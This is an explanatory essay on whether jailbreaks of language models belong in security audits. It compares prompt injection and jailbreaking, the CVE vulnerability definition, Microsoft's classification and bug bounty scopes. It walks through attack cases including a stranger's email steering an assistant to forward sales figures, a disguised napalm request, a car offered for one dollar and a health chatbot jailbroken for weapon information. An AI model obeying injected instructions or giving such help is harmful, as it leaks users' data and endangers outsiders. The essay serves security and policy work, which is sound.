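# Whether jailbreaks of language models belong in security audits or only in alignment evaluation

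## What a jailbreak is and what a security audit examines

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its safeguards should make it refuse. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and generates text in response; ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on one. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and users have long looked for wordings that get an answer anyway. Security teams, bug bounty organisers and AI developers disagree about what a successful jailbreak exposes. Some treat it as a security vulnerability, others as a problem of objectionable content, and others as something for model evaluators to measure. Each view makes a different group responsible for finding and fixing the fault.

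### The parts of a language model product

Usually one company, the developer, trains and supplies the model, and another, the deployer, builds a product on it and runs it. One company can do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) on the security of such products, gives the example of a personal assistant that reads its owner's email and acts on it.

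The deployer of this assistant first writes a system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation and which explains its role and how to use its tools. The owner then types a request, such as to find the latest email with a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to a partner. The assistant needs tools for this, which are functions such as "search email" and "compose email". The model writes a call to a tool, and ordinary software executes it. The assistant also needs documents, in this case the emails. Many products fetch documents by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages that resemble the user's question and sends them to the model with the question in one prompt.

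HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide for security testers, points out that the system prompt, the user's question, retrieved documents and tool outputs all reach the model as one stream of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and that nothing in the stream marks which parts the model should take instructions from. The user typically sees little of this material. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, lists tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and developer instructions among the hidden parts.

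Safeguards sit at several points in this arrangement. Some are in the model itself, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. Willison notes that Llama 2, a model from Meta, strongly resisted harmful requests even without a system prompt. Others are part of the product. In his example, ChatGPT's connection to the image generator DALL-E 3 relied on instructions in the prompt to restrict what images the system would make. A company can also add classifiers, smaller models that inspect requests or answers and block those they classify as prohibited, and it can monitor use or check who holds an account. Who can repair a safeguard depends largely on where it is. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but it usually can't retrain a model that another company supplied.

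### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted text, mixed with an application's trusted instructions, changes what the application does. Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In that attack, a website inserts a visitor's text into a command written in the database language SQL, and the database executes some of the text as part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command. Language models have no equivalent, as HackerDNA observes, because they receive instructions and data in the same stream.

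Prompt injection comes in two forms, which differ in who supplies the text. In the direct form, as Real Python defines it, the person at the interface supplies the instructions, and in the indirect form a third party places them in material that the system takes in. Set beside a jailbreak, with a harmless example of each:

- **Jailbreak:** a user gets a chatbot that its developer trained never to swear to swear in a limerick.
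- **Direct prompt injection:** a user gets a translation app to talk like a pirate.
- **Indirect prompt injection:** a page of software documentation makes a chatbot answer as a gerbil.

In June 2024 someone built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation for one of Willison's programs and asked it about the meaning of life. The documentation had nothing on the subject, but the search method ranks passages by similarity and so always returns something. It returned a release note containing a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and the chatbot replied as one. Nobody had planted the text, and Willison called the case an accidental injection.

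An attacker can also use the same mechanism to do harm deliberately. For example, Willison's email assistant may read a message in which a stranger tells it to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. If the model does so, the assistant's owner loses data without having typed anything unusual. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user attacks the safeguard, an indirect injection like this one often makes the user the victim.

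### One word, two meanings

In a post of 5 March titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) distinguishes jailbreaks, which attack the safety measures built into a model, from prompt injection, which attacks an application built around a model. By his criterion, prompt injection requires that someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. A person who sends a request straight to a model with no system prompt or documents may jailbreak it, but this is not prompt injection because there are no trusted instructions to subvert.

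He cared about the difference because he thought the stakes were unequal. In his account, a jailbreak usually led to an embarrassing screenshot. At worst, a model might help somebody commit a crime they could not have managed alone, though he knew of no real instance. He made that judgement in early 2024 about much weaker models than today's, so it may not hold for current ones. The harm from prompt injection depends on what the application can do. A translation app with no tools or access to private data can do little more than embarrass its owner, whereas an assistant with access to an inbox can leak the contents.

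Willison concedes that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. If a product's safeguard is text in the system prompt, a user who overrides that text performs both attacks with one input. Jailbreaking techniques can also defeat defences against prompt injection, particularly those that use a second AI model to detect attacks. His criterion sorts attacks by how they work, so the same input can fall into both categories.

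The most widely cited list of risks in large language model (LLM) applications, the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 (OWASP, 2024), uses the words differently. Its publisher, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of software flaws many security teams work from. The list ranks prompt injection first and defines it as any case in which a prompt alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. It also states that "Jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection" in which the input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. OWASP's definition of prompt injection doesn't require a mix of trusted and untrusted text, or even an attacker. In one of its scenarios, a job applicant polishes a résumé with a language model and unknowingly triggers an instruction that the employer put in the job description to catch AI-written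 applications.

Yet according to the same OWASP entry, safeguards in system prompts and input handling help against prompt injection, while effective prevention of jailbreaking requires continuing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A deployer can add such safeguards, but the updates fall mostly to the developer. Even a tester who accepts OWASP's grouping therefore has to ask which company could act on a given finding.

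Usage has not settled since. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 description of prompt injection was fairly narrow and close to jailbreaking, and that by 2025 it had widened to distinguish more clearly between direct and indirect techniques. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* says each attack can help the other but calls them "two distinct techniques". Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* says its writer changed his mind after a public exchange in which Willison explained the distinction. OWASP (2026) again ranked prompt injection first in the new edition of its list, published in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) paraphrases the current definition as input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application developer did not intend. That wording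 is broad enough to cover most jailbreaks.

### What the choice of word does to a contract

A security audit examines a product for ways an attacker can breach its security policy. The policy is the set of rules, written or implied, for who may read, change or do what in a system. For the email assistant, the policy might be that only the owner may read the inbox or cause the assistant to send mail. The client and tester agree beforehand on a written scope, which covers the systems the tester may touch, for how long, and which classes of fault to look for.

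Suppose a deployer hires a firm to test its assistant "for prompt injection", and a tester gets the model to write an abusive poem that its training should have prevented. If both sides use the definition in OWASP's 2025 list, the poem is a finding. If they use Willison's definition, and the tester did not interfere with the deployer's instructions, the poem is out of scope and the firm did not have to look for such output. A client who reads only that the testers found no prompt injection cannot tell whether anyone tried a jailbreak.

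The opposite mistake probably does more harm. A client who thinks jailbreaks only produce rude output, and who calls them "prompt injection", may remove "prompt injection" from the audit's scope. The audit would then skip testing whether a stranger's email can make the application send out sales figures. Willison describes the same error among people who buy protection. A detection product trained on known jailbreaks might block a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story but miss the hostile email, because the email targets one particular application and resembles nothing in the training examples. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by Pillar Security, itself a vendor, criticizes product pages for promising "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks they address.

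Scope also affects what a tester may lawfully try. HackerDNA, which sells training in offensive security, warns readers that prompt injection against someone else's assistant counts as unauthorised access to whatever the assistant can reach, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain. It tells them to get explicit written authorisation first. A tester who interprets the scope too broadly therefore risks breaking the law.

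OWASP's list is a weak basis for settling such questions because it is an awareness document, though testers do cite its numbered entries in their reports. Invicti reports that for the 2026 edition, OWASP gave three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to recorded incidents, and that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP explains this by saying that well-defended teams have few incidents to record. That may be right, but the ranking still reflects how worried practitioners are. A client who copies one of its headings into a contract also has to specify which attacks the heading covers.

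### Four kinds of testing

A security audit is only one occasion when someone might try to jailbreak a model. Four kinds of testing are common, and people in the field use their names loosely.

| Kind of test | Who does it | On what object | For which client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test or security audit | A hired firm or an internal security team, over a fixed period | One product, with its accounts, data and tools | Usually the deployer |
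| Bug bounty | Any outside researcher who accepts the published rules | The products that the rules list | The company that runs the programme and pays for valid reports |
| Red teaming | A group that plays the adversary, in-house or hired, sometimes a large crowd | A model, a product or the organisation around it | The developer or the deployer |
| Model evaluation | The developer's researchers, a government institute or an independent evaluator | The model itself, often before release | The developer, and those who rely on its claims about the model |

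A penetration tester attacks a product as an intruder would and reports each way in. For products that contain a language model, OWASP recommends treating the model as an untrusted user and testing whether the trust boundaries and access controls around it hold. The tester assumes that someone will eventually jailbreak the model and examines what it could then reach, so one more successful jailbreak adds little. HackerDNA advises testers to start with the tools and data the model can reach and to leave jailbreaks in the chat window until last, because they are the least valuable findings even though they make the best screenshots. This is a penetration tester's view, and it fits products whose main danger comes from what the model is connected to.

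In a bug bounty programme, a company pays researchers for reporting flaws that meet its published rules. According to HackerDNA, many programmes still exclude model behaviour, or accept prompt injection only when the researcher can show an effect on a connected system. HackerDNA names no programmes, so its claim is an impression of the market rather than a count. Companies such as Microsoft have published their own classifications for deciding which reports about AI qualify as vulnerabilities.

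Red teaming has the widest meaning of the four. OWASP's *Resources Library* describes a manual for red teaming generative AI that covers security, safety and robustness together, in eight phases that include reconnaissance, exploitation and an assessment of impact. A client who orders "a red team" may thus get a test for data theft, a test for harmful answers, or both. Red teams also vary in scale. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in an October 2025 paper that Willison reviews, tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection partly through an online competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, which is more effort than most audits could buy. The participants defeated every defence they faced.

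Unlike the other three, model evaluation typically produces a measurement under stated conditions, and only incidentally a list of things to repair. Two kinds of evaluation are easily confused. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model's own conduct matches the intentions and values its developer trained it to follow, although some authors also use the term for tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests. A safeguard evaluation tests how much effort a person needs to get prohibited help from the model.

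Testers could find a jailbreak in any of these tests, and they will have different obligations to different clients when they do. The dispute is therefore about which of these tests should include a search for jailbreaks, and when a failure must be fixed as a security defect.

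## When a model's misbehaviour counts as a security vulnerability

Whether a company has to fix a jailbreak as a security defect depends on what the company counts as a vulnerability. The usual definition is the one used by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed faults. Each fault has an identifier, so that suppliers and customers can be sure they mean the same one. CVE-2024-3303, for example, is a fault in GitLab, a platform for software projects. According to the record in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a ticket that only some users may read. Nobody disputes that a fault like this is a vulnerability, but it is harder to decide whether a jailbreak is one.

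### The CVE definition

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. They bind the numbering authorities, which are the suppliers, research groups and other bodies that judge whether a reported fault qualifies as a vulnerability. The rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that permit "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

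For the email assistant described earlier, confidentiality fails if a stranger reads the inbox, integrity fails if the stranger alters or deletes messages, and availability fails if the stranger stops the assistant from working.

The semicolon leaves it unclear whether a fault has to meet both parts of the definition. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, includes definitions of both sorts. Under another CVE rule, numbering authorities should not count behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The rule's examples of an impact are more access for an attacker, less availability of a target, "or another violation of security policy". A breach of policy therefore seems to be enough by itself, so it matters which of a company's rules belong to its security policy. The rule that only the owner may read the inbox clearly does, but it is much less clear that a rule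 against swearing does.

Several other rules are relevant to jailbreaks, but they support different conclusions. Authorities may not decide a case solely on the type of technology, so they can't reject a report just because it concerns an AI model. But a way around "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. Classifiers are a good example of imperfect detection because they sometimes miss prohibited requests, and refusal training is arguably another.

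The rule on physical attacks suggests the opposite answer. These attacks don't normally count either, unless the supplier has built in a defence against them or made a supported claim that the product withstands them. In one of the CVE Program's examples, a product that deletes its user's data after several failed logins has a vulnerability if an attacker can bypass the deletion. By analogy, a supplier that promises its chatbot will never discuss weapons has made a claim that a jailbreak would disprove. The CVE Program does not draw this analogy, and a promise about content may not be a promise about security. If an authority still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier.

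### Four questions to ask of a jailbreak

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and describes two views of such faults. The first is that AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data, and so fall outside traditional threat models. The second, which the paper calls outcome-oriented, is that the mechanism matters less than whether the failure violates a security property. On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. The CVE definition is outcome-oriented, and vendors' policies mostly follow it. They put faults defined by security goals in scope 91% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks.

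Four questions follow from the definition, although the CVE Program does not list them:

1. Who is the attacker? It may be the user, as in a jailbreak, or a third party.
2. Whose interest does the attack harm? The definition covers harm to a system or its data, which may belong to the deployer, to another user or to someone else.
3. Which rule of the security policy does the attack break? If nobody has written the rule down, the tester has to infer it from what the product is for.
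4. Can the deployer repair the fault, or does the repair depend on the model's developer?

Whether a flaw can be fixed used to matter more to the definition of a vulnerability than it does now. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* quotes an older CVE wording, which says that mitigation "typically involves coding changes". That wording suits a mistake in a program better than a tendency in a trained model. Under the current CVE rules, authorities should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a fix does not disqualify a jailbreak.

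The question still matters for deciding who has to act. The CVE Program has a rule for products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functions. Each product that uses those functions insecurely gets its own identifier, unless there is no secure way to use them, in which case a single identifier covers all the products. If a deployer lets a model send email without the owner's approval, the fault is in the deployer's product, because the deployer could have required approval. If no deployer could prevent a certain jailbreak, the same reasoning would place the fault in the model.

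### How Microsoft separates security from content

Microsoft publishes a classification that its security staff use to triage reports about AI systems. It rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. An attack that takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if it needs no action from the victim and Important if it needs some interaction, such as clicking a link. For example, it is Critical if an email assistant reads a hostile message by itself and forwards its owner's sales figures. Microsoft rates input perturbation, in which an attacker slightly alters a valid input so that the model gets it wrong, in the same way.

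Both ratings require a victim other than the attacker. Microsoft stated this explicitly when it announced the first version in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. A manipulated response that only the attacker saw was out of scope, while one that reached other users, or was used in decisions about them, was more severe. This excluded most jailbreaks, because the user who performs one is usually the only person who reads the answer. Microsoft still encouraged researchers to report such cases through the product's ordinary feedback channel, as they would other non-security bugs.

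Whether a model's misbehaviour counts as a vulnerability can depend heavily on the policy someone has in mind. Microsoft, for example, at first listed extraction of a system prompt as a type of vulnerability. It now says that extracting one "is not considered to be a vulnerability", but it rates extraction of another user's confidential input as Important. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, however, includes a September 2026 record for OpsTree REMS, whose users could get its assistant to disclose hidden instructions. The record gives a severity score of 5.3 out of 10 (medium) and notes that the instructions would help an attacker prepare further prompt injections. The two positions are compatible if one company regards its system prompt as confidential and the other doesn't.

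Microsoft's classification puts harmful output in a separate table with eleven categories, including hate speech, self-harm, election misinformation, chemical or nuclear weapons, and "inappropriate language", which covers profanity. Microsoft decides whether each issue is in scope for investigation but does not rate its severity. In deciding, it considers how detailed the response was, whether the information was already available and how the user interacted with the model.

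Microsoft's security scale measures harm to other users of the system. This keeps reports of a model swearing out of the queue for security repairs, which seems right. However, a report that a model gave new and detailed help with a chemical weapon also gets no severity rating, because the people the weapon would hurt need not be users. Microsoft may well treat such a report as urgent anyway.

### When a jailbreak affects many services

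*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), by CERT/CC, focuses mainly on harm to outsiders. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, especially those that affect several suppliers. Its note of 25 April (VU#667211) describes one jailbreak that worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and another that worked on seven of the eight.

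CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought the risk was greater because nearly the same wording worked on every affected service, which suggested a weakness common to many AI systems. An attacker could use them to obtain phishing emails, malicious code or material about weapons and drugs. CERT/CC added that the attacker can also hide behind the legitimate service.

The attacker here is the user, and only the AI companies can repair their models. But the harms that CERT/CC names fall mainly on people outside the service, such as those who receive the phishing emails. The service loses no data and keeps running. The jailbreaks therefore meet the CVE definition only if a company's rules about harmful content are part of its security policy. CERT/CC refers to "security and safety guidelines" together but does not argue that content rules are part of security policy.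 Its note lists no CVE identifier.

In an older case of the same kind, the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that CERT/CC issued a vulnerability note about the flaw in 2019, but that it never received a CVE identifier. A CERT/CC note is therefore weak evidence that the CVE Program would count a jailbreak as a vulnerability.

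The companies' replies don't settle the matter either. DeepSeek called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" and denied that it was a vulnerability in the system's architecture. CERT/CC says that various vendors changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but its note includes no statement from any company except DeepSeek, so the others' views on the classification are unknown.

By contrast, NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* treats the fact that a technique works on many models as a reason not to give a model its own identifier. NVIDIA supplies AI software and so has an interest in where the blame falls. It argues that an identifier is useful when it points customers to a specific fault they can fix. If nearly every model is susceptible to jailbreaks, an identifier for one model gives its customers no new information. NVIDIA compares the model to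 a database that executes a malicious query as designed. In its view, the fault is in the application that passed the query on, so any identifier should go to the application. NVIDIA's one possible exception is a model that someone has deliberately corrupted during training.

The comparison works well for an application that lets a model read private data and send email, but less well for a chatbot whose only fault is answering a prohibited question. NVIDIA says the application should have detected or limited the hostile input, but a deployer can't always do this reliably, and it was the developer who promised that the model would refuse. NVIDIA's strongest point is the practical one that CVE identifiers are a poor way to record a weakness that almost every model has. But the weakness may still be harmful, and the developer may still have a duty to reduce it.

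In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from its AI working group's survey of members on which cases deserved an identifier. By October, the group had a draft playbook for suppliers of AI products. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. This view is close to NVIDIA's position but allows for exceptions.

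### A wider word: flaws

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee would avoid broadening the meaning of "vulnerability". They point out that many serious complaints about AI, such as bias against a group, involve no breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also argue that one bad output often proves little, because people expect machine learning models to make mistakes. A report of an easy, repeatable way past a spam filter is valuable, while a report of one missed email is of little use. Likewise, a report of a jailbreak that works nearly every time is more useful than a report that a chatbot swore once by accident.

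Their alternative is the "flaw", which they define as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. The supplier would define the intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that explains the model's purpose and known limits. A reporter would submit examples of the behaviour, and the supplier would check that they support the report and conflict with the card. If the supplier rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel.

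Under this scheme, whether a jailbreak is a flaw depends on what the supplier has promised. Suppose a supplier discloses in a model's card that the model can produce hate speech. A deployer then adds a second model to detect hate speech, and states in its own card that the product blocks it. If a user gets hate speech out of the product, the product has a flaw, but the underlying model may not. The scheme thus identifies which rule the attack broke without requiring anyone to decide whether that rule concerns security.

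A weakness of the scheme is that suppliers write the cards, so a supplier could reduce its number of flaws simply by promising less. For example, one of the paper's sample scope statements excludes prompt injection because the model has no protections. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which would bring a use the card did not mention into scope if many people adopted it. Even so, a flaw can be anything from a biased image to a serious data leak, so a company can learn little from the word alone about how quickly to act.

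*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, including Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes a trial of flaw reporting. In August 2024, 495 participants looked for problems in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel decided whether their reports justified changes to the model's documentation, and paid participants who showed that the public needed a clearer account of its purpose, abilities or hazards. A successful report could therefore improve the documentation without doing anything to prevent the reported behaviour. Because the panel came from OLMo's own safety programme, the trial did not test independent appeals.

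### The definition applied to four cases

The table below applies the four questions to a shop assistant, a car dealer's chatbot, a web page that displays a model's output, and a healthcare company's chatbot.

| Case | Attacker | Interest at stake | Rule at issue | Can the deployer repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user makes a shop's assistant swear | The user | The shop's image | What language the assistant may use | Partly, with a filter |
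| A chatbot "agrees" to sell a car for one dollar | The user | The dealer's money, if the sale stands | Who may set a price | Yes, by keeping prices outside the chatbot's control |
| A model's output runs as code in another person's browser | Whoever influenced the output | That person's data and account | Who may act as that person | Yes, in the web page's own code |
| A user gets harmful content from a healthcare chatbot with no access to data | The user | The company's reputation | Which subjects the chatbot may discuss | Partly, with filters and narrower instructions |

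Under the definition, a product clearly has a vulnerability if it displays a model's answer on a web page without making sure the browser treats it as plain text. Browsers run code that they find in a page, so an attacker who influences the answer may be able to run a program in a reader's browser and use the reader's account. This is true whether or not the attacker needed a jailbreak, and the deployer can repair the fault without retraining the model. Cattell and colleagues cite a comparable fault that the CVE Program has accepted, CVE-2023-29374, which let an attacker run code remotely through a language model.

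The swearing assistant is almost as clear a case. The user gains no access, nobody loses data and the shop stays open, so there is no security impact. That would change if the user could make the assistant swear at other customers. The user would then control what the shop sends them, and they would have reason to worry about what else an attacker could put in those messages.

Whether the car dealer's case counts as a security vulnerability depends on what the chatbot could do. In December 2023 a visitor to a Californian dealer's website got its chatbot to offer a new Chevrolet for one dollar and call the offer legally binding. If the chatbot could only write text, it didn't change the price in the dealer's records, so the integrity of the dealer's data was intact. Whether the dealer had to honour the offer is a question of contract law, which a security tester can't answer. The definition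 plainly covers the attack in Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), in which researchers used prompt injection to make an AI agent book a trip for $0. That agent had the authority to make a booking, so the attack produced a false transaction as well as a false statement.

The healthcare case is the hardest to classify because a security company took the report seriously even though the tester found no access to data. In *Unmasking Harmful Content in a Healthcare Chatbot*, Wallace describes testing a chatbot that answered questions about health insurance plans. He did the work for Synack, which sells security tests by outside researchers. He looked for a route to customer data, a database or the operating system and found none. He then jailbroke the chatbot and obtained information about an illegal drug and an incendiary weapon. He reported this as a valid finding because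 it could harm the client's reputation. By his account, Synack acknowledged that such faults can have severe reputational consequences without compromising data.

Wallace's evidence about access came partly from asking the chatbot which tools it had. A model can describe its tools wrongly, so a client would also want someone to check the configuration. But if he was right about the access, the finding does not fit the first part of the CVE definition, which does not mention reputation. Adding reputation to the definition would not be sensible, because almost any embarrassing output, including the swearing, would then qualify.

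The second part of the definition is more open to interpretation. A healthcare company could reasonably treat a requirement that its chatbot discuss only insurance as a security rule. The CVE Program tells numbering authorities that they should generally accept a supplier's own decision that its product has a vulnerability. The company's view would therefore carry a lot of weight, and another company with the same chatbot could reach a different result. The definition doesn't specify whether a rule about content ought to be part of a company's security policy.

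## The argument for leaving jailbreaks out, premise by premise

Each company therefore has to decide whether to treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. It usually records the decision in the rules of its bug bounty or its vulnerability disclosure programme, which also takes reports but pays nothing. Google and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes. Open WebUI, which makes a chat interface that organisations install themselves and connect to a language model of their choice, also excludes them.

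No single company gives every reason for leaving jailbreaks out, but the reasons fit together into one argument. The first three premises below come from Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review of a programme that began in October 2023. The fourth comes from the rules Google (2023) published when the programme began, and the fifth from Open WebUI's *LLM Output Unpredictability*.

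1. A jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it.
2. A model may have endlessly many jailbreaks, so nobody can finally fix them.
3. Staff can't reliably reproduce a reported jailbreak or tell whether it duplicates an earlier report.
4. The user could have found the same answer elsewhere.
5. The defect is in the model, so the maker of an application can't repair it.

If all five premises are true, a programme that paid for jailbreaks would spend its budget and its engineers' time on reports that lead to no repair, while reports of stolen customer data waited in the same queue. A company can decline jailbreaks on these grounds even if it thinks they are harmful, as long as it thinks its security staff have more important work.

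### How common the exclusion is

Google moved its AI bounties into a separate programme in October 2025. Jailbreaks remained out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. They were still out of scope in August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the main developers' rules in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026).

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, but excluded jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary private campaign into a standing Bio Bounty Program. It pays for universal jailbreaks, techniques that unlock a whole class of prohibited answers, in this case about biological risks.

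Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, goes further by paying for jailbreaks of other companies' models through its bounty program, 0DIN, at the rates listed in 0DIN's *Program Scope*.

| Programme | Treatment of a jailbreak report | Examples of what else it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI programme (SecurityWeek) | Out of scope; users report it through the product's feedback button | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, for up to $20,000 |
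| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Out of scope | Hijacking of a victim's AI agent, if it works at least half the time |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | Partial successes, for smaller sums at OpenAI's discretion |
| Open WebUI | Out of scope by itself | Input that triggers a flaw in Open WebUI's own code or controls |
| 0DIN | $500 to $1,000 | Escapes from the sandbox in which a model runs code, for $2,500 |

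The best evidence for the industry as a whole is a survey by Piao and colleagues of 264 vendors, drawn from the companies that Gartner, a market research firm, lists in nine categories of AI product. They searched for each vendor's disclosure policy on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, where websites publish their security contacts. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors. Of the other 168, only 48 had a policy that mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

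The researchers divided the relevant passages of those 48 policies into 422 units and labelled each by theme. To check the labels, two of them separately labelled the same 100 units. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (a score that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). One researcher then labelled the rest.

In the survey, vendors accepted jailbreaks in three of 11 mentions (27%) and faults defined by security goals in 29 of 32 (91%). The difference is large enough to take seriously, but if one more vendor had accepted jailbreaks, the 27% would have been 36%. That figure also covers only the few vendors that had written a rule on jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues did not examine red teaming and could not measure private bounties, so we can infer little from their figure about how many companies look for jailbreaks by other means.

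They also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI reports of any kind. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five mentioned reproducibility and four called the risk low. Only two said they couldn't patch the fault. Vendors more often doubted that there was anything worth repairing than that they could repair it, although the supposed impossibility of a repair gets a lot of attention in debates about jailbreaks.

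Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further than the survey and claim that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They know the reporting channels firsthand, and people who do this work would also benefit from better ones.

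Microsoft is a partial exception to their claim, because it decides case by case whether to investigate harmful output. Piao and colleagues also found eight vendors that sent AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel. This suggests that few developers pay for jailbreak reports, but more than two accept them.

### Harm outside the user's own session

Google's first reason is that jailbreaks "typically impact a user's own session", which makes their effect on users hard to assess. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products until October 2025, applied this reasoning. They excluded prohibited content that a user generated in their own session, but included a prompt injection that the victim couldn't see and that changed the victim's account.

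Piao and colleagues make a comparison that supports Google's case. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. The writer is responsible for the letter, and the spell-checker has worked as intended. On this view, AI products differ only in that people expect their makers to prevent more harm.

The premise is correct about access, since jailbreaking a plain chatbot doesn't let the user read anyone else's data. But the user can use the answer outside the session, as with the phishing emails that worried CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, trains its members in jailbreaking so they can get help with weapons and plan attacks. Google itself wrote in its review that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" whatever the reasons for excluding them.

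The spell-checker comparison fails for a related reason. Makers of spell-checkers don't train them to refuse to correct abusive letters, so the user has no safeguard to defeat. Model developers do train their models to refuse some requests, often because they think the answers could hurt people outside the conversation. The premise is a good reason to treat a swearing chatbot as much less serious than a data leak, but a poor reason to ignore an answer that is dangerous in itself.

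### Whether an endless supply makes repair pointless

Google wrote that there may be an infinite number of jailbreaks for any model and that it may be "completely infeasible" to mitigate them fully. In a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, OpenAI called model security issues a poor fit for bounties because they aren't separate faults that engineers can fix directly.

The evidence so far supports them. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it examined. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

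A company can make jailbreaks harder to find without eliminating them. According to CIR Magazine, AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak and now need longer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that repairs need long-term work across many disciplines. They say some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Their essay gives no figures for this, and blocking one class doesn't block the others. But if they are right, one good report can help a company block many jailbreaks besides the prompt it contains.

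Google's abuse rules contain a better reply than either of these. Google describes abuse risks as "often inherent to product features" and asks for protections that limit exploitation at scale, since disabling the feature is often the wrong response. In Google Maps, for example, it will consider a report of a technique that gets large numbers of fake reviews past its detection systems, but it doesn't want a report that one particular business has fake ratings. Google accepts reports of such techniques even though there are presumably endless ways to fake a review.

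A jailbreak programme could make the same distinction by rewarding techniques and rejecting single outputs. OpenAI's Bio Bounty does roughly this by asking for universal jailbreaks. The premise that jailbreaks are endless is therefore a strong reason not to pay for every prompt that works, but a weak reason to refuse reports of new techniques.

### Reproducing reports and recognising duplicates

Google's account of the practical difficulties is the most persuasive part of its case. Closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and a problem may disappear and come back as the company adjusts its training. Even under identical conditions, a prompt may work only some of the time. An engineer who has a clear video of the bad behaviour may still fail to reproduce it, and not know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens once in a hundred attempts.

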